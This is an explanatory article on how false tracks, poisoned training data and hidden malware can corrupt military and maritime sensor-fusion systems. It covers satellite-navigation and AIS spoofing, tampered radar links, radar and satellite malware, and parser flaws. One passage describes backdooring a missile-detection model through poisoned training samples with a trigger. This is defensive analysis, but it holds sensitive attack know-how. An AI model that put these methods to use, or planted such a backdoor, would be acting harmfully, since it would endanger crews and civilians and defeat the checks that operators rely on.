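# Spoofed Tracks, Poisoned Data and Hidden Malware in Military Sensor-Fusion Systems

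## How sensor reports become a shared picture, and how they can be malicious

A military sensor-fusion system combines reports from radars, satellites, ships, aircraft and radio data links into one display of which objects are present, where they are heading and whose they are. Commanders rely on this display, called the common picture, when they send a patrol to look at a ship or fire a missile at an aircraft. *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires* (Williams, 2026) describes a current example, the U.S. Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which builds a single air picture from many kinds of sensor so that a radar in one unit can supply the target for a weapon in another. The resulting data can go to a person for a rapid decision or directly to a system that engages the target automatically.

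A network of this kind also spreads errors, so a false report that enters at one radar or radio can reach every display that draws on it. An adversary may plant such a report. People sometimes call the danger "malware disguised as track data", a phrase that covers four things: a well-formed but untrue report, a record whose contents attack the software that reads it, a record that corrupts a model trained on it, and malicious software inside a trusted sensor or computer that emits false reports. These do harm at different points between the sensor and the commander.

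### One aircraft, from echo to decision

Suppose a fighter is flying back to its carrier at night while a nearby cruiser handles air defence for the group. The cruiser's radar sends out a pulse and turns the returning energy into a detection, a single measurement with a position and a time. The returning energy also contains clutter, meaning unwanted echoes from the surroundings. An infrared sensor supplies only a bearing, while a radar supplies range as well (Law, Gliponeo and colleagues, *Detecting and Tracking Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*). At this step the system assumes that the energy bounced off an actual object and that the radar's supporting instruments are right. Wright (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors*, reports an experiment in which the second assumption failed. Electromagnetic interference against the heading sensor that orients a ship's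 radar was enough to make the radar image jitter and swing wildly.

Tracking software builds a track from a series of measurements. It keeps a running estimate of the fighter's position and motion, predicts where the fighter will be at the next detection, and compares each new measurement with that prediction. A measurement that falls within a statistical limit, called the association gate, updates the track. The software assumes that an echo close to the predicted position came from the same aircraft. Each track also has a number. *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes* (2003), in which the SIAP System Engineering Task Force set out standard measures of air-picture quality for the U.S. services, describes the track number as the tag to which information and directives attach. If two aircraft fly close together and the software swaps their numbers, what operators knew about one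 may now be attached to the other.

The carrier and an airborne radar aircraft may both be tracking the same fighter. *Label Hijacking in Track Consensus-Based Distributed Multi-Target Tracking* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2026) notes that sending every raw measurement to a central computer is often impractical. Units therefore commonly exchange finished tracks instead. Software on the receiving side works out which incoming tracks match its own, merges each matched pair into one fused track that gives more weight to the more certain of the two, and chooses a common label.

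Fusion also assumes that the sender observed the object at all, which is a larger assumption than the earlier steps make. Calatrava and colleagues model a network whose nodes have no information about what their neighbours can observe. A node therefore cannot check whether a neighbour physically observed the track it reports, and accepts the track as valid. This limit is an assumption of the simulation, and a real network whose units have each other's positions and radar coverage could, in principle, check reports better. Good records of provenance, meaning which source produced a piece of data and what has happened to it since, would also help, although their reliability depends on the system that fills them in. *Multiplatform sensor fusion* (Arévalo Nogales, 2024) describes a NATO tracking standard, STANAG 4676, that links each track to the participant and sensor behind it and lets a user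 trace a composite sensor back to the original sensors.

The fused track now has a position and a speed, but it does not yet show whether the aircraft is friendly or hostile. Identity comes partly from Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio challenge to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies in code, and partly from what the aircraft reports about itself over a data link. The identification process uses the track and any replies to assign a category such as friend, hostile or unknown. The SIAP task force calls a track that has not yet gone through this process "pending". Such a track still counts as actionable, because it has a number and an operator can see it. The crew assumes that a reply comes from the aircraft in question and that the absence of a reply means no friendly transponder is present. A missing reply could also mean that the ship's own equipment has failed.

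The next step is threat evaluation, which scores tracks by how dangerous or urgent they appear. Steinberg's *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* places it in the upper levels of a widely used data fusion model, where level 2 assesses the situation and level 3 assesses its likely impact, including threats. Threat evaluation is automated because there can be so many tracks to score. Hudson Institute's *The Pentagon Must Not Falter in Its Drive to Network Its Weapons* describes a threat assessment program inside IBCS, intended for when thousands of targets fill the radar screens. Because such a program works on fused data, its scores depend on every assumption made in the earlier steps.

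The final stage is display and decision. In the SIAP task force's scheme, each participant sees tracks from a central store on its own system, which takes in both local sensor data and reports from remote networks. A symbol based on the ship's own radar can appear beside one relayed from a distant unit. The decision-maker, who may have only a minute, works from those symbols and what the crew says about them.

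### Sensors that observe, and objects that describe themselves

A radar can detect an object without its cooperation, but a cooperative report depends on the ship or aircraft to work out its own position and broadcast it with its name. These reports can include information a radar cannot easily measure, such as a call sign, a destination or, over a data link, remaining fuel. But the receiver learns only what the sender chose to transmit, and a transmitter can broadcast reports for a ship that is somewhere else or does not exist.

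The main cooperative system at sea is AIS, the automatic identification system. According to *AIS transponders*, a page from the UN shipping agency IMO, ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages must carry it. The transponder takes the ship's position from its electronic position-fixing system, usually satellite navigation, and broadcasts it with the ship's identity, course and speed. A moving ship reports every 2 to 12 seconds, depending on its speed and whether it is turning, and an anchored ship reports every three minutes. The crew enters some other data by hand, such as whether the ship is at anchor.

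AIS is getting somewhat harder to tamper with. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024) call for a mechanism that detects when the equipment is disabled and prevents unauthorised changes to the data. They also allow only an authorised manufacturer's agent to change the ship's permanent IMO number. The new standards apply to equipment on ships ordered from 1 January 2029, and to equipment delivered to other ships from that date. Older installations can stay under the older rules. These measures protect a ship's own equipment, but the standards don't require receivers to authenticate broadcasts, so they do little to stop someone from transmitting false messages from other equipment.

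ADS-B, short for automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast, does a similar job for aircraft. The aircraft determines its position, normally by satellite navigation, and broadcasts it along with an identity. The surveillance is called "dependent" because it depends on what the aircraft reports. Researchers treat these reports as a reference because they are plentiful and usually accurate. *Stone Soup* (2025), a study of tracking algorithms, takes recorded ADS-B positions as ground truth and generates simulated sensor detections around them. That is reasonable for scoring a tracker on ordinary traffic, but a poor assumption in airspace where someone has a motive to send false reports. In *SpoofTrackBench* (2025), a benchmark for tracking drones under spoofing, radar supplies the motion, ADS-B supplies the cooperative identity, and a disagreement between them raises a warning. The warning still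 needs interpretation, since an aircraft with no working ADS-B transmitter and a radar phantom both appear as a radar track with no matching broadcast.

Tactical data links are the military networks over which units exchange tracks, orders and status. The best known is Link 16, which the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000) describes under its American name, TADIL J. It is an encrypted, jam-resistant radio network whose members transmit in assigned time slots. Each member periodically broadcasts its own position and identity, and members with radars or other sensors also report tracks of objects they detect. The guide lists the self-reports among the link's most important benefits because they help prevent friendly fire.

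Encryption makes Link 16 a much harder target than AIS or ADS-B, since an outsider without the keys cannot simply join in. But it does not prevent an authorised terminal from sending a wrong position. The link's quality score for tracks has a similar limit. It grades positional accuracy from 0 to 15, with zero marking a report that is not in real time, so a false track could still carry a high score if its position is reported precisely.

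### False tracks that nobody intended

Air pictures contain false tracks even when no one is attacking the system. Clutter can produce a run of detections that looks like motion, and a mistake in association can split one aircraft into two tracks. The SIAP task force calls a track spurious if it corresponds to no object, and calls tracks ambiguous if an operator can see more than one for the same object and the system has not linked them. Suppose a display shows 50 tracks, and 45 of them correspond to 40 real aircraft. The share of spurious tracks is (50 − 45)/50, or 10 per cent, and the ambiguity is 45/40, or about 1.13 tracks per aircraft. A perfect picture would have no spurious tracks and an ambiguity of 1.

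Calculating these figures requires knowing what was really in the sky, which is possible in an exercise with instrumented aircraft but usually not in a battle. The task force acknowledges that even in exercises, uncontrolled civilian traffic can make it impossible to tell whether a track was spurious or came from an unlogged airliner. The measures also don't identify what caused a spurious track, so one produced by sea clutter counts the same as one created by an enemy.

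Calatrava and colleagues reserve "spoofed tracks" for those an attacker injects, as distinct from the false tracks that false alarms and association errors produce. The distinction matters because trackers have defences against chance errors. Designers commonly model clutter as random, and software often confirms a track only after several consistent detections, which an attacker can supply. An attacker can also do harm without adding a lasting phantom track. In Calatrava and colleagues' three-sensor simulation, a spoofed track shadowed a real target, took over its label while the target was out of view, and passed the label to a different object. Every remaining track may then correspond to something real, with one mislabelled, so a count of spurious tracks would not reveal the attack.

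Misidentifying a track can be dangerous even when no attacker is involved. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. The radar tracks were of real aircraft, but the aircraft were wrongly identified. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship's crew mistook the first for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Link 16 had already dropped out repeatedly, that IFF was failing intermittently without the knowledge of the watchstanders on duty, and that the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar. The lack of a friendly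 reply was therefore weak evidence of a threat, but the crew treated it as strong evidence.

The Navy blames more than equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The investigators also judged the captain's decision wrong given the information available at the time. Nobody has suggested an attack, but the case is relevant because a wrong identity passed through a modern warship's entire chain, including human checks, and ended in a missile launch, so an adversary who wanted the same result would be targeting a process that can fail without interference.

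Telling accident from intent is just as hard at the sensor itself. Wright observes that attacks can imitate natural wear and interference, and that built-in tests look for outright failure, so a sensor that still works, but badly, may pass them. He proposes comparing sensors of different types and training detection software on examples of both attacks and natural faults. The training depends on having examples of the attack.

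### Four kinds of malicious data

A spoofed report has the correct format and plausible values, but the object it describes is absent, in a different place or of a different kind. Spoofing is part of a wider practice that researchers call false data injection, which means altering or adding measurements or tracks on their way to an estimator. Wright's examples include false echoes on a radar screen and altered AIS identities. A search for malicious code finds nothing because the software handles a spoofed report exactly as its designers intended.

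A record that carries a malicious payload attacks the software that reads it. The position it reports may be accurate, because the harm comes from how the receiving program processes the contents. *Providing Cyber Situational Awareness on Defense Platform Networks*, published by the U.S. defence information centre CSIAC, describes a civilian parallel in which code carried in a television broadcast exploited a flaw in a smart TV's web browser and gave the attacker full control of the set. A compromised station could have reached every vulnerable television in range. Military track processors use quite different software and inputs, and the example is not evidence that anyone has attacked one this way.

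A poisoned training record does harm through the model that later learns from it. Arévalo Nogales describes a system that estimates how far to trust a sensor's measurements by comparing past ones with AIS reports. When a tracked ship is broadcasting AIS during an operation, the system can use those reports for further training, and gives them higher priority. This design depends on accurate AIS data, so a ship that misreports its position could lead the model to treat an accurate sensor as unreliable. Arévalo Nogales does not test that possibility. Law and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model for detecting hypersonic missiles by poisoning its training samples, so that it performs normally until a chosen trigger appears. They regard the threat as immediate, though they cite no incident in a missile-warning system.

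A compromised component is a trusted sensor, processor or program that an attacker controls. *Malicious Logic Insertion*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack methods, describes how an adversary adds hidden malicious logic to a seemingly benign part of a system already in use. Wright thinks malware is most likely to get onto ships through insiders who introduce it in software and firmware updates. His precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made the readings from industrial centrifuges look normal while the machines spun until they broke. The same approach could make a radar hide a real aircraft as easily as show a false one.

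| Kind | Point of harm | What the operator sees | Why a check for another kind may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed report | Tracking, fusion and the decisions that follow | An ordinary symbol for something absent, elsewhere or misidentified | A malware scan or format check passes it, because it is valid data |
| Payload-bearing record | The program that reads the record | Perhaps nothing, perhaps a crash or odd behaviour | The reported position may be true, so comparison with radar finds no conflict |
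| Poisoned training record | The model, when it next learns | Nothing at first; later a wrong class, score or ranking | Each record may be harmless to the live picture, and the effect appears long afterwards |
| Compromised component | A trusted source that other systems rely on | Normal-looking reports from a known sender, or a gap where an object should be | Encryption and sender checks pass, because the sender is genuine |

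An attack can move from one row to another. If a payload-bearing record succeeds, its receiver becomes a compromised component that can send spoofed tracks under a genuine identity. If those tracks are archived, they may become training data for a later model. Some attacks fall between rows. The "compromised node" in Calatrava and colleagues' model is a sensor whose communication channel the attacker controls. The sensor's radar and software may be working properly, so inspecting the sensor alone may reveal nothing wrong. Its neighbours still receive false tracks in its name.

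## Where false data enters

An attacker can introduce false data almost anywhere between an object and the display. Sensors require the least access, because an attacker with a suitable transmitter can send a false signal to a radar or navigation receiver without touching a military network. The link between a radar and its fusion centre is harder to reach, and controlling a trusted component may require an insider at a supplier. But data that enters further in skips every earlier check, and sometimes the only check left is a comparison with a source the attacker doesn't control.

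### Signals aimed at the sensor

A transmitter that imitates an echo can make a radar detect an object that isn't there. The attacker must be within range of the antenna and know roughly what signal the radar expects, but needs no password or connection to the ship or station. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites similar experiments on self-driving cars. In some, researchers added false points to the output of a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the car detected phantom objects. In others, they saturated the sensor with high-intensity signals.

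Tracking software treats a false radar echo as a genuine measurement, and format checks accept it, because the antenna did receive the energy. Checking against a second sensor of a different type or at a different site is a better test, since the attacker has to deceive both sensors consistently. Disagreement between the sensors doesn't prove the echo is false, however, because an infrared sensor can miss a real aircraft behind cloud.

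Satellites have another exposed signal, the radio downlink that carries their data to the ground. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a ground transmitter overpowered a downlink and inserted false wildfire imagery. The false images reached the ground station without passing through the satellite. One proposed defence uses a neural network to learn the fine hardware signature in each satellite's radio waveform, so that a ground station can recognise a different transmitter. It offers no protection against false data from inside the satellite, because the satellite's own transmitter sends that data.

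### Satellite navigation

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Those signals are faint when they reach the ground, and a nearby transmitter can overwhelm them. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) distinguishes jamming, which drowns the signal in noise until the receiver can't fix its position, from spoofing, which sends a stronger counterfeit that the receiver accepts as real. A jammed receiver may show that it has lost its position, but a spoofed one can keep producing precise coordinates that are wrong.

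A spoofing transmitter within range of an anchored tanker can make the ship's receiver calculate a position at an inland airport. The tanker's AIS transponder then broadcasts that position under the ship's real name, and other ships and shore stations plot the tanker at the airport. The crew has done nothing dishonest, and the transponder is working correctly. A check on the sender's identity would pass because the message did come from the tanker. An aircraft with a spoofed receiver broadcasts a wrong position over ADS-B in the same way.

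An experienced crew may recover its true position from radar or landmarks and steer safely, but that doesn't correct the position the ship broadcasts. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Todd Humphreys, whose laboratory studies navigation security, described the effect on other ships as "chaos on your electronic chart display". One transmitter can affect every unprotected receiver in range, so false tracks can be a side effect of an attempt to confuse drones or missiles.

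The largest recent example occurred around the Strait of Hormuz, after the war between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Early in the war, the maritime intelligence company Windward counted more than 1,100 ships affected by GPS interference in 24 hours and identified at least 21 new clusters of interference. The ships' reported positions included airports, a nuclear power plant and places on Iranian land. Windward's *GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* reports more than 1,650 affected ships on 7 March, with at least 30 clusters from Kuwait to Oman.

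Many of these reports were easy to reject. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) describes about 120 vessels that appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi in May, reporting speeds of nearly 50 knots while their positions stayed the same. About a dozen others reported more than 100 knots near the border between Oman and the United Arab Emirates. A computer can catch such errors without a second sensor by checking whether the position is on land, whether a merchant ship could reach the reported speed, and whether that speed matches the change in position.

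A pattern from 10 March was less obviously false. According to Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, the tracking platform MarineTraffic found ships off Ras Al Khaimah that appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, although they weren't following those tracks. The long line of ships revealed the interference. Ships often head for the strait from there, so software that examined each ship separately might have accepted some of the reports.

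Later accounts suggest that the interference continued, but the counts come from different organisations and don't form a reliable trend. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British centre that takes incident reports from merchant ships, put reports of interference in early August below their March peak. In November, Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, put the number of ships affected at up to 1,000 a day and blamed Iran. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* cites the security company Dryad Global, which also linked the anomalies to Iranian naval exercises and electronic warfare. Iran is a plausible source, but false positions in AIS data show where receivers were affected, not who was transmitting. Any country defending a port or base against satellite-guided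 drones has a reason to interfere with the same signals.

The problem also occurs outside the Gulf. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) summarises Georgia Institute of Technology research on AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels. The researchers found 31 areas of persistent abnormal activity, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of large-area spoofing. They detected activity in the Red Sea months before the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025. RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, attributes the grounding to spoofing. The earlier activity makes that more plausible but doesn't establish that the ship's receiver was being spoofed when the ship ran aground. This kind of study is also better at finding interference that displaces many ships at once than a small error in one ship's position.

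Spoofing can change where an autonomous drone actually flies. In May 2026, Lithuania accused Russia of using false satellite signals to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace. Livingstone reports that Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. The signals came from Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. On 7 May, a stray drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May, a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down another drone, believed to be Ukrainian, over Estonia. The next day, a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters and closed the airport.

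A radar tracking one of these drones would show its correct position, even though the drone's own navigation system was wrong. Air defence would still have to work out whose drone it was and whether anyone meant it to be there. Russia's intent is also uncertain. Livingstone reports that the interference rises when Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. That fits Lithuania's accusation, but it would also happen if Russia were mainly protecting its ports and refineries and didn't much care where the drones went.

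Spoofing does not always work. Vanlyssel and colleagues cite 63 live attempts to spoof the navigation receivers in Starlink internet terminals. The terminals resisted spoofing because they cross-checked signals from several satellites. A receiver that rejects a counterfeit signal prevents the false report. If the receiver accepts the signal, the fusion system has to detect that a properly identified ship is reporting the wrong position.

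### Feeds that pool other people's reports

Companies and volunteer networks collect AIS and ADS-B messages from many receivers and publish them as one internet feed. An attacker can broadcast a false message near a contributing receiver, or become a contributor and submit a message that nobody broadcast. The second approach requires only an internet connection and a feed operator who accepts the data.

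Pooling data from many receivers removes some of the evidence needed to check a message. A coastal station can measure a signal's strength, and sometimes its direction, but a customer of the feed may receive only a name, a time and a position. If the operator records which contributor supplied each message, an analyst can check whether other receivers in range heard it. This works well near a busy port, but in the open ocean only one receiver or satellite may be able to hear a ship at all. Public feeds have carried fake warship tracks and, as gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reported, a phantom tanker that seemed to have passed an American blockade.

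Official assessments also use commercial data. In its advisory of 10 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center, JMIC (2026), used figures from the data company S&P to count ships passing through Hormuz. It warned that the figures covered only vessels transmitting AIS and might miss those affected by navigation interference. In September, a JMIC update reported that independent tracking data showed single-digit numbers of transits in each direction, while U.S. naval data showed an average of about 30 a day. Ships that had switched off their transponders probably explain much of the gap, so it isn't a measure of spoofing, but it shows how incomplete a picture can become during a war when it depends on ships reporting their own positions.

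A ship's identity can be wrong even when its position is right. UKMTO's August overview lists ships that passed through the strait over a 24-hour period and marks five of them as having false flags. The five claimed registration in Senegal, Mali, Madagascar, Nicaragua and Comoros. Radar can confirm that a ship is present, but an analyst has to check the registry to confirm where it is registered.

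### The link between radar and fusion centre

An attacker needs access to a communications link to change a radar's reports on their way to the fusion centre. *An Analysis and Simulation of Security Risks in Radar Networks* (2025), from researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, examines this attack on a centralised network, in which each radar sends its measurements to one centre. The centre aligns the measurements in time and space, groups those that belong together and calculates the tracks. In the paper's scenario, the attacker controls the link from one radar and can read and change its measurements, because nothing protects their integrity.

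The researchers consider an attacker who gets into a wired network by connecting equipment to a maintenance port, bringing in malware on a USB drive or tapping the cable. To attack a wireless link, the attacker must be within signal range and break any encryption. The researchers point out that operators often send data unencrypted over wired networks because they assume that nobody outside can reach them. Wright raises a related concern about the U.S. Navy's planned Integrated Combat System, which would let commanders pair any sensor with any weapon. The same connections could give an intruder access to many more sensors.

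The study simulates two radars, A and B, tracking an aircraft for 50 seconds, with a report every two seconds. The attacker changes only B's measurements and adds no messages, so monitoring message volume would not reveal the attack. The researchers then measure the average distance between the fused track and the real flight path.

| Change to radar B's measurements | What the fusion centre produced | Average error of the track following the aircraft |
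|---|---|---|
| None | One accurate track | 8.38 m |
| All measurements removed | One track, based on radar A | 14.22 m |
| Positions mirrored around the radar | The real track and a false one | 14.22 m |
| Coordinates reduced by 50% | The real track and a false one | 14.22 m |
| Coordinates reduced by about 1% | One slightly distorted track | 45.15 m |
| Both coordinates shifted by 50 m | One slightly distorted track | 34.11 m |
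| Error varied over time | One track that appeared to weave | 78.35 m |

Large changes did little damage to the real track because the altered measurements fell outside its association gate. The fusion centre stopped combining them with A's and started a second track, which created a false aircraft but left the real one in almost the right place. Smaller changes stayed inside the gate and pulled the combined estimate away from the aircraft. The greatest error came from a pattern designed to vary over time without splitting the track. The experiment shows that a larger false offset causes a larger error, as earlier studies had suggested, but only until the gate rejects the data.

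The simulated aircraft flew at about 140 metres per second, so an average error of 78 metres is little more than half a second of flight. That would hardly affect a decision to send a patrol, but it could matter for a weapon guided by the track. The apparent weaving may be more important, since an operator could mistake it for an evasive manoeuvre.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a third radar. Without an attack, the average error fell slightly, to 7.87 metres. When attackers altered B's data and removed C's, the error rose to 79.56 metres, about the same as when the two-radar system was attacked. When they altered both B's and C's data in a coordinated way, it reached 107.52 metres. The third radar therefore offered little protection once an attacker could remove or corrupt its data.

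The study recommends flagging measurements that differ from those of most radars and checking whether the reported motion is physically possible. With only two radars, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which radar to trust. If an attacker controls two links out of three, the majority may be false. Encryption and digital signatures would address tampering on the link more directly, unless the attacker also controls the radar that signs the data.

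The experiment follows one aircraft through a simple simulated path and begins after the attacker has gained control of the link. It shows what false measurements can do to this kind of fusion algorithm, but not how often someone could get into a working military network.

### Malware that changes a ship's radar picture

A vulnerable link can also be inside a single ship. A modern bridge connects the radar antenna, compass, AIS transponder and displays through a shared navigation network. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (Longo, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes malware designed to exploit this network. The standard formats that carry sensor readings and radar images on such a network don't authenticate the sender, so a program on any connected computer can read the traffic and add messages that appear to come from the antenna.

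Longo and colleagues assume that the ship's network has no connection to the internet. Their attacker gets the malware aboard through the supply chain or during maintenance, and can't send it instructions afterwards. The malware therefore has to use the ship's own data to determine the ship's position, what is nearby and when to act. The researchers argue that this would take a skilled and determined attacker. But the attacker wouldn't need control of the radar workstation, because malware on another computer could carry out the attack.

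Researchers tested three attacks. The first covered the radar display with false echoes, which would be obvious to the crew but could leave them without a usable radar. The second created a ghost ship that appeared to approach from the victim's right, where the collision rules require the victim to give way. The third changed the apparent course of a slower vessel that the victim was overtaking, so that a dangerous situation seemed to resolve itself. In the second and third attacks, the malware also generated matching AIS messages, so an officer who compared the radar with AIS would have found that they agreed.

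That last feature matters for fusion because comparing radar with AIS loses its value if both pass through a network the attacker controls. Someone looking out of the window could still expose the ghost ship, unless it was dark or foggy. The researchers designed the malware to recognise such conditions.

The tests connected a ship simulator, with simulated sensors, to a commercial radar display. The researchers ran each attack 25 times, with two to eight ordinary ships nearby. All 75 runs met their criteria for success, which concerned what the radar displayed and calculated. No crew took part, so the results don't show how many officers would have changed course. The false radar traffic never exceeded about 1.15 per cent of the legitimate traffic. Adding echoes should work on any display that follows the standard. Removing them depended on how the tested display handled unusual messages,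 so it may not work on other manufacturers' equipment.

Longo and colleagues also built a detector. It monitors the navigation network and learns how the ship's own radar normally behaves, including how steadily its antenna turns and how its messages follow one another. It detected all the malicious messages in the display-flooding and changed-course attacks, and 99.21 per cent in the ghost-ship attack. About 0.1 per cent of messages caused false alarms.

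Even that false alarm rate produces frequent alerts, because a radar sends so many messages. Across the 25 ghost-ship runs, the detector correctly flagged 1,256 malicious messages and wrongly flagged 900 legitimate ones. That is an average of 36 false alarms per two-minute run, or about one every three seconds. Software could group them before alerting the crew, but someone would have to tune it carefully for a voyage lasting weeks. The method also depends on the false messages disturbing the normal pattern of traffic. An attacker who controlled the antenna's own processor could put false echoes in the antenna's regular messages without disturbing that pattern.

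### A trusted component that reports falsely

Vanlyssel and colleagues examined that deeper kind of compromise in a satellite. They used NOS3, a NASA simulator that runs satellite flight software with simulated hardware and a ground station. They disguised their malicious program, SOLO, as an auxiliary component from an outside supplier. It targeted the star tracker, an instrument that uses the positions of stars to work out which way the satellite is pointing.

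SOLO went through the normal process for adding a component. It compiled without errors, started normally and caused no warnings in testing, because its malicious functions stayed inactive until the software had been running for a set time. Once active, it switched off the real star tracker and sent false readings in its place at the same rate, one per second. The ground station accepted them as legitimate. An operator who turned the star tracker on saw a status message confirming that it was working, although SOLO had disabled it.

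The deception worked because the satellite's internal message system, the software bus, identifies a component by the label on its messages and doesn't check which program sent them. *SpyChain* (2025), a related study that uses the same simulator, notes that suppliers typically provide finished programs and interface descriptions but not source code. The company assembling the satellite can test how a component behaves, but can't easily see what else it might do later.

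Investigators would have trouble reconstructing the attack. The ground station's logs recorded commands sent from Earth and data received from the satellite, but not the internal command that disabled the star tracker. The archive stored SOLO's readings as the star tracker's, so provenance records would have shown the wrong source.

A satellite pointing in the wrong direction can cause a fusion system to put a real object in the wrong place. From an altitude of 500 kilometres, an error of a tenth of a degree shifts the aim of a camera pointed straight down by almost 900 metres on the ground. Vanlyssel and colleagues showed that the ground station accepted the false readings, but they did not test for an effect of this kind or establish how large an error would disrupt a mission. They ran their tests in simulation, on one instrument, and assumed an attacker with inside access to a supplier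 and detailed knowledge of the satellite's interfaces. They know of no publicly confirmed case in orbit.

Operators can still check the satellite's reported orientation against another instrument or a physical model of its motion, though many small satellites carry only one star tracker. An onboard monitoring program could also look for unusual commands, such as one component switching off another. Both approaches use scarce power and computing capacity.

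The harm a compromised sensor can do depends on how much the system relies on it. Hallyburton and colleagues studied this in self-driving cars that combine cameras with lidar. Their attacker controlled one sensor and saw only its data, with no access to the car's main computer. To avoid detection, the attacker had to deliver the false data on time and include a plausible number of points. Attacks on the camera alone had little effect on safety, because the fusion software relied on lidar for the three-dimensional position of objects. Attacks on the lidar could cause emergency braking or a collision. When the researchers added a monitor for disagreement between the sensors, the success rate of attacks that created false objects fell below 20 per cent.

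Researchers disagree somewhat about which route an attacker would choose. The radar-network study rates supply-chain attacks as difficult and tampering with a link as the better combination of feasibility, stealth and effect. Wright expects malware to reach ship sensors mainly through insiders and software updates. The choice probably depends on the system, since a fixed radar with an unencrypted cable is open to different attacks than a warship that receives regular updates from contractors. Wright adds that malware could lie dormant until a certain date, until the ship reached a certain position, or until a sensor picked up a particular visual or radio signal. An attacker could use such a signal to activate the malware from outside the ship without a network connection.

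## Malicious code carried inside a data record

In the ship and satellite experiments, the malware was already on board when it began to send false data. An attacker can also get into a system through a record that carries a malicious payload, which can make the receiving program crash, reveal information or run the attacker's commands. This is what "malware disguised as track data" literally means.

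The attack depends on a mistake in the software that reads the record. A program that handles all input correctly will reject the record or display it harmlessly. A malicious record therefore tends to work against only one program, and often only certain versions of it, whereas a spoofed position can mislead any system that accepts the report.

### How data becomes an instruction

A track record reaches a computer as a string of bytes. A part of the program called the parser divides the string into fields such as latitude, speed and name. Some fields have a fixed size. Others come with a number for their length, and a type code identifies the layout. The sender chooses all of these numbers, so the parser has to check them before using them.

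Suppose a program reserves 128 bytes of memory for a message, then copies in 1,000 bytes because that is the length given in the message. The extra 872 bytes overwrite whatever the program stored next to the reserved space. Programmers call this mistake a buffer overflow, and it usually crashes the program. But nearby memory may contain the address of the code that the program will run next, and an attacker who can overwrite that address precisely may be able to take control of the program. Operating systems have protections that make this hard, so an overflow doesn't always let an attacker run code.

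A parser can also miscalculate a length. It might find the size of a message's contents by subtracting a four-byte header from the stated length. If the stated length is three, the answer should be −1, but computers usually store sizes in a form that has no negative numbers, so on a 64-bit machine the result wraps around to 2⁶⁴ − 1, or about 18 billion billion. GCVE's *CVE-2025-67269* (2026), an entry in a public register of software flaws, describes such an error in gpsd, a program that reads data from navigation receivers. The program tried to process the enormous number of bytes and used up all the processor's time. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-67268* describes another gpsd flaw, in which the program accepted a message's count of visible satellites without checking it. An excessive count corrupted memory and might have let an attacker run code.

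Text can do harm without corrupting memory. Many systems store tracks in a database that takes commands in the language SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting a ship's name into it, a suitably written name can end the intended command and start another. A web display has a similar weakness because web pages mix text with code. If the server inserts a callsign without marking it as plain text, the browser may run it as code, a flaw known as cross-site scripting. In both cases the parser may have read the text correctly, and the harm comes later, perhaps when an analyst opens an archived track.

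### From a warning in 2014 to attacks by radio

*A Security Evaluation of AIS*, by Balduzzi, Wilhoit and Pasta, was an early warning about ship tracking, published in 2014 by the security company Trend Micro. Most of its findings concerned spoofing. Three popular ship-tracking websites accepted the researchers' false reports, including reports of a fictional ship whose route spelled out a word across the Mediterranean. The paper does not report that an AIS message ran code on a computer.

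The researchers' 2014 conference presentation, *AIS Exposed*, pointed out that AIS messages end up in ordinary back-end software. It warned that a flexible message type, used for information such as weather and passenger numbers, could carry input designed to cause an overflow or inject database commands. Its example was a database error in back-end processing. Such an error suggests that the software wasn't handling the message's text safely, but it falls far short of giving an attacker control of the computer.

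Balduzzi and colleagues reported their findings to the websites and international standards bodies in September 2013. The radio standards body, ITU-R, told them it would consider improving the security of AIS. About a decade later, Kessler and Zorri, in *AIS Spoofing*, still described a protocol with no way to authenticate a sender, detect an altered message or tell when a message was sent. In their example from April 2024, a chart display off Florida showed about a dozen ships. Two were replays of tracks from early 2021, and nothing on the display distinguished them from the real ships.

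The lack of authentication lets anyone with a suitable transmitter deliver a record that carries a payload. Digital signatures would reduce the number of people who could do so, but they wouldn't fix a faulty parser.

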